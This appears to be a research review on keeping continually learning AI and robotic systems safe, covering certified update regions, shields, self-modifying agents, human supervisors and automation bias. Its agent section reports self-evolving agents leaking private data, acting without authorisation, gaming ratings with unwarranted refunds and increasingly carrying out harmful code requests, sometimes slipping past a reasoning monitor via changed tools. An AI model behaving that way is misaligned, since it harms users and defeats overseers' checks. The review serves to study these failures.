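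*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to larger networks. It uses interval bound propagation on ranges of parameters instead of inputs, and widens those ranges as far as it can while the worst case still meets the requirement. Calculating the bounds takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm and any new data, even data an attacker has chosen, because the projection step removes whatever part of an update would move the parameters outside those ranges.

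This resembles the proof-based gate that Scrivens tested, which accepted only changes smaller than a verified radius. A region with a separate range for each parameter is more flexible because it can allow larger changes to parameters that have little effect on the property. The projection step also keeps part of an update that the gate would have rejected completely.

In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' experiments, the requirement was a minimum average accuracy on a task the network had already learned. They can only measure accuracy on a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic and needs a margin. If N test cases played no part in choosing the region, the margin at 95 per cent confidence is

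√(ln 20 / 2N)

With 10,000 cases this is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to one in 10,000 would take about 150 million cases. The requirement also covers only an average, so rare conditions would need their own requirements.

### Room to learn

A region that contains only the current parameters is safe but allows no learning. Maximizing the region's size doesn't always help much, because the method may widen the ranges of parameters that hardly matter and leave the important ones almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the regions that left the most room for the next task appeared early in the calculation, before the regions reached full size.

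They tested this on handwritten digits, which a small network learned two at a time. With an ordinary region around what it had learned first, the network reached 20 per cent accuracy on its second task. They then used a small amount of data from the second task to choose which 82.5 per cent of the parameters to freeze. Accuracy on the second task rose to an average of 73 per cent, though it varied a lot between runs. This method requires developers to know something about the next task before it arrives.

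The bounds also loosen as a network gets deeper, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. In the test on a larger image classifier, the researchers trained the whole network on the first task and only its final layer after that. In the tests with large language models, they trained a single layer on top of each model's frozen output. Those tests show that the method works with a large model's output, but the guarantee covers learning in only a small part of the model.

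Each additional task the developer wants to protect adds another region, and the parameters have to stay where all the regions overlap. The overlap can only shrink as tasks accumulate, so a system that learns for years under such guarantees may eventually be unable to learn more.

### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error. Its main example is Frozen Lake, a computer game in which a character must cross a grid of ice squares without falling into a hole. The system first learns one map and then adapts to a second with holes in different places. The aim is for it to still avoid the holes in the first map after adapting to the second.

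The user provides a rule that labels a move unsafe if it could lead directly into a hole. The method uses this rule to list every square of the old map with at least one unsafe move, along with the safe moves from that square. It then searches for a region of parameters in which the network ranks a safe move highest on all those squares.

The network gives each move a probability, and the character takes the most probable one. If M moves are safe, the method requires their combined probability to be above M/(M + 1). With two safe moves, for example, the combined probability must be above 2/3. At least one safe move then has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe moves together have less than 1/3, so the most probable move must be safe. After every learning step, the method moves any parameter that has left the region back to its edge.

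The researchers compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted learning and with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for the old task but sets no hard limit. On a four-by-four grid, they averaged the results of ten training runs:

| Method | Safe attempts on the old map | Reward on the old map | Success on the new map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted learning | 10% | 0.00 | 100% |
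| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 0.30 | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

SafeAdapt preserved safety on the old map without reducing performance on the new one. On larger grids, up to eight by eight, it still made no unsafe moves on the old map but did slightly worse on the new one.

In a second game, where the character collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, all the methods completed the old task without an unsafe move. But after unrestricted learning or elastic weight consolidation, the network still ranked an unsafe move highest in about 7 per cent of the situations where one was possible. The character never reached those situations during the tests, so only the proof covered them.

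The proof assumes that the game has a finite number of situations and moves, so the method can list every dangerous situation. It also assumes that each of these situations has at least one safe move, that the original network already prefers safe moves by the required margin, and that the character always takes the most probable move. A small grid easily meets these conditions, but a road does not because positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list every dangerous situation.

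### What the guarantee covers

The most important limit is that the guarantee covers only the old task. Anisimov and colleagues prove that the character won't walk into a hole on the first map, but it may still fall into holes on the second, both while it learns and afterwards. To extend the guarantee, someone would have to label the unsafe moves on the new map, obtain a network that is safe there, and calculate another region.

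The same is true if the old environment changes. If a new hole opens on the first map, the proof still holds for the original map, but the character may walk into the hole. In driving, the equivalent might be a new type of vehicle or a junction with a new layout. Certified regions therefore keep a system from losing an ability it has already shown, but they don't show that it meets the minimum standard in conditions nobody has specified. An assessor needs to know this when a system moves to a new city.

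### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and prove properties of the system around it. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the system, and a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup when waiting longer might make it impossible to keep the system safe.

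Suppose a driverless shuttle travels at 10 metres per second and the backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second every second. The monitor checks the situation ten times a second. If the learned controller accelerates at up to 2 metres per second every second until the next check, the shuttle travels another 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 metres per second. It then needs

10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.4 metres

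to stop. The monitor must therefore start braking if a stationary obstacle is within about 11.4 metres, and the shuttle will then stop in time. This holds whatever the learned controller does, including after an update that makes it much worse.

But the calculation depends on how quickly the shuttle can slow down. If the road is wet and it can slow by only 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 21.8 metres in total to stop. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure would start braking too late, and the shuttle would hit the obstacle at about 7.2 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour. This would happen even though the proof's logic is correct, because the proof assumes a dry road.

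Verifying a backup controller is easier than verifying a system that drives through traffic, but the proof still needs a model of how the machine moves. In one competition benchmark, verifiers must prove that a learned controller can stabilise a drone. To make the problem manageable, its proposers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof would therefore apply to the approximation, and engineers would have to show separately that the real drone moves in nearly the same way.

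In another benchmark, verifiers check whether learned safety certificates are correct for simple control tasks. A certificate marks some states as safe, and the verifier must show that those states obey the safety limits and that a system starting in one of them never leaves the marked set. Three tools answered all twelve queries, and the certificates were correct in six and wrong in six. But these tasks involve only two to six variables, such as a position and a speed, and no other road users.

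### Shields

A shield checks each action the learned system proposes and replaces any that could lead to danger. This requires looking more than one step ahead. On the frozen lake, a square without a hole can still be unsafe, because every move from it could end in a hole.

To find such traps, a program first marks all the holes. It then marks every square from which every available move might lead to a marked square, and repeats this until there are no more squares to mark. The shield blocks any move that might lead to a marked square. If the map is correct and the character starts on an unmarked square, it always has at least one permitted move and never falls into a hole.

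A shield doesn't depend on the parameters of the learned system, so it keeps working after any update. It gives the system much more freedom to learn than a certified region does. It also works in new conditions, as long as its model covers them, because safety there doesn't depend on what the system has learned.

Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield may hide that the learned system is forgetting how to behave safely. This matters only if the shield sometimes fails. Suppose the system proposes a dangerous action once in 100 hours and the shield misses one dangerous action in 10,000. An accident happens about once in a million hours. If an update makes the system propose a dangerous action every hour, the rate rises to one accident in 10,000 hours, although the shield is as good as before. Engineers should therefore record how often the shield intervenes and treat an increase as a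 warning.

This calculation also assumes that the shield's failures are unrelated to the learned system's, as does the argument for running three programs and taking the majority result. If both rely on the same camera, glare could make the learned system propose a dangerous action and prevent the shield from detecting it, so engineers have good reason to give a safeguard its own sensors.

### Where the guarantee comes from

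With either kind of safeguard, the guarantee comes from the safeguard rather than the learned system, and depends on how accurately the safeguard models the world. This is usually worthwhile because a braking rule is much simpler than a driving policy. Engineers can verify the rule once and leave it unchanged while the learned system improves. They can also measure quantities such as braking distance directly, but they can't tell whether a driving policy will brake by inspecting its parameters.

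However, the specification gap can reappear in the safeguard. A rule against hitting pedestrians requires something to detect them, and if a neural network does that, the guarantee again depends on the network. A stricter rule against hitting anything solid can use radar or laser measurements of distance instead. But the vehicle may then brake for a plastic bag, and unnecessary braking on a fast road can cause a crash.

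A run-time safeguard also needs a safe fallback. A shuttle on a quiet street can usually stop, but stopping on a level crossing is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup controller has to keep flying it and eventually land it. Switching off an insulin pump is safe only for a limited time.

Some tasks have no safe action that a simple program could choose. A system that reads scans for tumours must report whether there is a tumour, and either answer is harmful if it is wrong. A shield can't block the wrong answer without a way to determine the right one. The system could pass the scan to a doctor instead of answering, but it would then rely on human correction.

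## Experiments on systems that keep learning

When a system has to give the answer itself, as in reading scans for tumours, no simple safeguard can make up for a bad update. The system has to keep its existing abilities while it learns new ones. Researchers can test this by measuring its performance before and after it changes.

### Forgetting old tasks and failing to learn new ones

A neural network uses the same parameters for everything it has learned. Training on a new task adjusts them to suit the new data, which can destroy an earlier ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happened in Anisimov and colleagues' frozen-lake game when the system learned a second map without restrictions.

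In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) say that today's large language models stay largely static after release because of forgetting. They warn that a model that kept learning could accidentally lose its safety training.

A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network.

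*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether larger models avoid plasticity loss. The researchers trained language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (not counting those that encode words) on a series of languages, then measured how well each could still learn Vietnamese, which they had left out of the series. Plasticity loss appeared in models across this range. It started later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the delay. Plasticity loss also appeared when the mix of training data stayed the same throughout, so long training may be enough to cause it. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, so applying the trend to today's models is an extrapolation.

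Loss of plasticity matters for safety because developers rely on retraining to repair faults. If a model has lost plasticity, a fault discovered late may be harder to train away than the same fault would have been at the start.

### Updates that break correct answers

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a system got right and the new version gets wrong. An update can cause many negative flips and still raise average accuracy. For example, Wu and colleagues' gate installed an update to an image classifier that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, but 954 of the 25,000 test images went from right to wrong.

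If the standard is only a maximum error rate, negative flips do no harm as long as the update corrects at least as many errors as it introduces. They matter when the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones, or when they fall mostly in one condition that has its own error limit. They also matter when people have learned which cases the old version handles reliably and have stopped checking them.

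### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, read files and carry out tasks over many steps. Some agents change their own instructions, memory or tools after each task while the model's parameters stay fixed. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with copies that could not change themselves.

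The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. In the first half of each test, they received feedback on whether they had completed ordinary tasks, but not on safety, and could revise themselves in response. The researchers then stopped further changes and gave both versions new tasks, all of which an agent could complete safely. Failures included giving private information to the wrong recipient and acting without authorisation. One agent, for example, had built a tool that removed sensitive details only on request.

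In 720 tests with three language models, agents that changed themselves completed 47.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for unchanged copies. The changed agents had 316 safety failures, a rate of 44 per cent, while the copies had none. The researchers had rewritten each task up to five times to find versions that the changed agent would fail and the unchanged copy would pass, which largely explains the copies' perfect record. The 44 per cent rate is therefore not an estimate of how often self-modification makes tasks unsafe.

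The results for every version of every task, including those the search rejected, are less one-sided. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the unchanged agents failed 833 times and the changed ones 1,105 times. Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, about a fifth of those that had been safe before, and only the unchanged agent failed in 242. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because an agent may act differently each time it does the same task. Chance alone would produce about as many differences in each direction, so the net increase of 272 failures is a better measure of the damage, although the tasks still came from a search for failures of this kind.

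In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let agents improve at programming and tested them before and after on an existing set of requests for harmful code. One agent summarised its experience of repairing software and kept the summaries in memory. Another system spent 20 rounds optimising its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows for each task. The researchers then tried to restore safety by adding an instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories only as references.

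| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow produced three solutions independently and tended to choose the most detailed one. For a harmful request, this was often the most harmful solution, although nothing in the workflow looked dangerous.

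Safety declined gradually in some systems and suddenly in others. When Shao and colleagues tested models that trained themselves on programming problems of their own making, the share of safe responses drifted down over 200 training steps. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, it had become much less safe. An engineer who tested the agent only at rounds 50 and 100 could have missed this decline for 40 rounds.

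The changes in these experiments were meant to improve task performance, and none was tested for safety before it took effect. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against approving updates on task scores alone. They are weaker evidence about agents that must pass a separate safety test for each update, as in the Seldonian algorithms. The percentages also don't apply to vehicles or medical devices, because refusing harmful requests is a different skill from avoiding accidents.

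Das and colleagues also built a run-time monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and blocks responses that look dangerous. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst with agents that had changed their tools, preventing only 55 per cent of the harm, because the fault could be in the tool's code while the reasoning looked harmless.

### What human corrections add to robot learning

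Researchers can test human correction directly on robots that learn by trial and error, because they can train the same robot with and without it. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robot arms on assembly tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard. A person first demonstrated the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practised, and the person could take over with a hand controller whenever it went wrong. The algorithm learned from both the robot's attempts and these corrections.

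For three tasks, the researchers repeated the training once without corrections and once without demonstrations or corrections. They also trained a robot only to imitate people, using the same number of attempts and corrections. Each figure is the success rate over 100 trials after training.

| Task | Trial and error alone | With demonstrations | With demonstrations and corrections | Imitation only |
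|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% | 29% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% | 46% |

For the memory card and the dashboard, corrections reduced failures from frequent to none observed. But corrections were not enough by themselves, since robots that only imitated people did far worse with the same help. The pan task shows little about corrections, because the movement is too fast for a person to intervene usefully and the imitation figure for that task comes from demonstrations alone.

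The person intervened less and less as training went on, and eventually not at all. The finished robot worked without anyone taking over, although it could not have reached that level without help. A falling intervention rate alone is not evidence of safety. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, treats autonomy and safety as separate measures because withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

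More recent experiments have examined how a learning algorithm should use human input. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a robot learned to put a peg in a hole with 100 per cent success after eight minutes of training. Without the part of the algorithm that imitates human actions, it reached only 20 per cent in half an hour. Without the part that adjusts the reward when a person steps in, it reached 92 per cent, and the person still had to keep stepping in. The robot received human corrections in both comparisons.

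Human input can also limit a robot's performance. *ReF-HIL* (2026) used human actions both to shape the robot's estimates of which actions were good and to keep its own actions close to the person's. Without the first use, success at routing a cable fell from 95 per cent to 46.7 per cent. Removing the second raised success at assembling gears from 95 to 100 per cent and roughly halved the time taken. The researchers suggest that keeping the robot close to the person's actions restricts improvement, particularly when the person's corrections are inconsistent.

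Correcting a system throughout training may have a similar effect. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a mechanism that intervenes automatically during training. When the mechanism stayed on the whole time, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell, which the researchers attribute partly to over-reliance on outside correction. Performance was better when the interventions stopped after the early stages.

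### Learning without anyone taking over

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has shown that robots can improve on some tasks without human corrections. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a model that controls a two-armed robot and learns from its own attempts to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. A second network predicts how close each attempt is to success, and the robot's model learns to favour actions that turned out better than predicted.

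Learning from attempts roughly halved the failure rate on the harder tasks. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except folding a wide variety of clothes. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot learned only from attempts in which nobody intervened, and after two rounds of 300 attempts it folded 50 per cent more items per hour.

The company also tried to remove one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. It started every attempt with the shirt in a position that often led to this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

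People still judged whether each attempt had succeeded, put the clothes back for the next one, and started each round of training. In box assembly they also took over during some attempts, but the company did not train the robot on the same task without that help, so the results don't show how much it contributed. According to *π*0.6*, corrections are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it might not find by itself. They help less with finer points such as speed, partly because even experts do not intervene consistently.

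On box assembly, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of learning, then doubled after the second. The company trained each new version from the same original model instead of the previous version because this helped prevent drift. That is a sensible precaution, but the result is closer to a series of frozen systems than to one system that keeps learning.

### Frequent success and reliable success

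A high success rate on difficult tasks can still be far below a safety standard. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In METR's measurements of May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only about 3 hours.

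METR's method assumes that success falls along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. If the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours, a curve of this kind through both points gives

odds of success = (16/t)^0.83

for a task that takes a person t hours. At 3 hours the odds are 4 to 1, which is 80 per cent. For 99 per cent success, the task would have to take a person less than four minutes. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, it would have to take less than a second.

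The last figure is unreliable because it lies far outside the range of the measurements. Even the starting point is uncertain, since METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours. The tasks are mostly software work, where an error seldom hurts anyone. But the calculation shows that frequent success is little evidence of a very low failure rate. A model that fails one task in five fails 2,000 times as often as a standard of one failure in 10,000 tasks allows.

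### Whether frozen systems degrade too

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that many systems should never stop learning, which would rule out freezing them after testing to avoid risky updates. The argument covers systems that learn by trial and error, still receive a reliable measure of their performance after release, and work in a world too complex for any fixed policy to be best. Such a world can change because of the system's own actions or outside events such as wear and new regulations. People may also change the system's goals, and the system will meet situations that were missing from its training.

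One experiment uses a simulated motor that has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there. In one version, rust gradually increases the friction in the hinge. The researchers compared a system that kept learning for 250,000 steps with copies of it that they froze every 30,000 steps, and repeated the experiment 30 times. As the hinge rusted, the frozen copies no longer pushed hard enough and their performance fell, while the learner stayed close to its best. Without rust, the copies did as well as the learner once it had mastered the task.

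The experiment supports the claim that a frozen system can perform worse when its environment changes, but the experiment's conditions favour learning. The simulation gives the learner feedback on its performance at every step, and letting the rod fall does no harm. Frozen copies trained with many levels of friction might also have performed better.

Behdin and colleagues also describe commercial successes. Cursor, a programming tool, updates the model that suggests code every one and a half to two hours. One update led to 21 per cent fewer suggestions, while users accepted 28 per cent more of those they saw. The ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system in 2021 that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers, and credits it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Both companies get feedback within seconds or minutes, and a poor suggestion or a slow pickup does little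 damage.

Dangerous failures provide much less feedback. If a system causes a serious accident once in a million hours, it can run for years without any signal that it needs to change. It will get plenty of feedback on speed, comfort and cost, and learning from that could make accidents more likely. Behdin and colleagues accept that their case depends on a trustworthy signal, and that a deteriorating sensor could corrupt what a system learns.

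They answer the safety objection by saying that fixed policies either degrade dangerously or need human intervention, which has its own risks. This is a good argument against freezing a system and leaving it unmonitored. But a company can freeze each version, monitor its performance, and replace it with a tested successor before it falls below the minimum. Behdin and colleagues object that this leaves people to decide when and how the system changes, but in a safety-critical task that may be a good reason to choose this approach.

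### Failures too rare for the laboratory

Physical Intelligence could correct the collar mistake through training because it happened often. If a robot made a dangerous mistake only once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 600 attempts would have about a 6 per cent chance of including one. In most rounds, the robot would have no example of the mistake to learn from, and the researchers would not know that the problem existed.

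A system that succeeds in all 100 of its laboratory trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More trials without a failure would lower that limit, and they are practical for quick tasks. Luo and colleagues' robot inserts a memory card in 4.8 seconds, so the 30,000 consecutive successes needed to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 would take 40 hours, plus the time to reset the task. A limit of one in a million would take more than five months. The trials would still cover only that robot, that motherboard and the variations the researchers chose to include.

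The severity of failures is harder to study than their frequency. Researchers design experiments so that failures do little damage, for example by limiting how hard a robot can push, and then usually count every failure equally, so a crushed hand would lower the success rate no more than a shirt left crooked. To study how a system behaves when a mistake could kill someone, researchers have to replace the person with a dummy or a simulation, and running more of these trials cannot show whether the system would treat a real person the same way.

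## Experiments on human supervisors

Developers often rely on people to catch the failures that laboratory trials miss. For example, a test driver watches the road while the car steers, and a radiologist checks a scan that software has already assessed. The safety this adds depends mainly on the share of the system's failures that the person catches.

### What a supervisor has to catch

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases and the supervisor catches a share c of those failures. The supervisor also makes mistakes, turning a share f of the system's good decisions into failures. The overall failure rate is

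p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

If f is zero, a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of failures reduces the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. To reach 1 in a billion with the same system, the supervisor would have to catch 99.999 per cent.

It would be very hard to show that anyone is that reliable. For 95 per cent confidence, an assessor would need to see the supervisor catch about 300,000 failures without missing one. The system would take 3 billion uses to produce that many failures, the same number of uses needed to test the person and the system together against the one-in-a-billion standard. The assessor could stage failures to save time, but someone who meets a staged failure every few minutes is probably more alert than someone who waits months for a real one.

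The supervisor's mistakes matter more as the system improves. In the example, the supervisor prevents 9 failures in every 100,000 cases, so a supervisor who causes more than 9 does more harm than good. If the system failed only once in a million cases, the limit would be 9 in 10 million. A driver who brakes for no reason usually does no damage, but a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis often does.

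People may also catch a smaller share of failures when failures become rarer. Suppose an update cuts the system's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, but the supervisor becomes less watchful and catches 40 per cent of failures instead of 90 per cent. The rate of uncaught failures rises from 10 to 12 in a million. The update would still pass a gate that tested only the system.

### Whether people improve on the system alone

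*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

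The effect of combining people with an AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

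One of the research teams they cite used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, while people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they introduced four more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected. The AI was also right 73 per cent of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

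If this pattern holds for safety-critical tasks, a supervisor helps most while the system is worse than the supervisor, and may do harm once the system is better. However, the experiments are weak evidence about dangerous failures. People get plenty of practice at finding an AI's mistakes when it is wrong in a quarter of cases. The experiments also measured average performance, so a human-AI combination that did worse overall might still have caught the few errors that mattered most. Results varied widely between experiments, and differences in task and relative ability explained only part of the variation.

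More recent evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, finds clear benefits in tasks such as spotting growths on an image. The benefits are less clear in open-ended diagnosis. In the one randomised trial that the review found, doctors working through written cases scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the trial shows that doctors can gain almost nothing from a tool that performs much better than they do.

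### Automation bias

One reason people miss a system's errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 suggestions wrong.

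Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the results cannot be explained by wrong suggestions being rare. The radiologists could also see the whole image, and could have reached the right answer by ignoring the suggestion.

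Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated such cases as clearly normal 19 times out of 30 without AI, but only 7 times out of 30 when they saw the false alarm. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI. The study had only about three readers at each level of experience, too few to show that experts are immune, and the mammography results suggest that they are not.

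AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. Trainees who changed the rating itself sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Agreement based on that trust does not give a hospital an independent second opinion.

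### Breast screening with fewer human readers

The mammography experiment used deliberately wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether patients do better or worse when radiologists work with a real system. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in a national screening programme by randomly assigning 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or an AI-supported procedure. In the AI-supported procedure, a system scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. This procedure required 44 per cent fewer readings, a little over one per examination.

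*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They include cancers that the readers missed.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
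|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the interval-cancer result as a fall of 12 per cent, from 93 cases to 82. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the trial doesn't show that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. It does show that the rate was not more than 20 per cent higher, which is what it was designed to test. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

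The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can cut much of its human reading without falling below its existing standard. But that standard is fairly low, since even the AI-supported procedure missed about one cancer in five. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test removing people altogether. The AI both sorted and marked the images, and the trial does not show how much each function contributed. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of the radiologists were experienced.

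Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives a more direct estimate of what the last radiologist adds. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), AI alone found 98 cancers for every 100 found by two radiologists, while AI and one radiologist together found 104, about 6 per cent more than AI alone. This gain is useful for patients, but it is far from the tenfold reduction in failures they would get from a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of them. The 6 per cent figure also excludes any false alarms that the radiologist added or prevented.

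### Losing skill while the system does the work

A competent supervisor may not stay competent. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, four centres in Poland introduced AI that points out possible growths, then randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

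The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. To explain it, the researchers suggest that constant exposure to such tools leaves doctors "less motivated" and less focused, according to Scientific American.

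After the AI was introduced, its use was assigned at random, so the doctors could not have saved it for difficult patients. But the comparison between the periods before and after its introduction was not randomized, and something else may have changed between them, such as the patient mix or the workload. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirming, and says that such studies do not show how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

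The loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of AI when it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If both results held in the same hospital, AI would need to be available in only about 30 per cent of examinations to make up for the losses in the rest. Patients as a whole could therefore benefit from AI even as their doctors lost skill. But the doctors would be less able to take over if the system failed, which matters if the hospital's safety case relies on them to do so.

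### The crash in Tempe

Unlike radiologists, who can usually look at an image again, drivers who supervise a car may have only seconds to react. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

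| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her ahead |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and holds back the brakes for one second |
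| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The system kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The design therefore depended on the operator to act when the system had failed.

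The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her last glance took about five seconds, nearly all the time she had before the crash, though short glances might have done no harm. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

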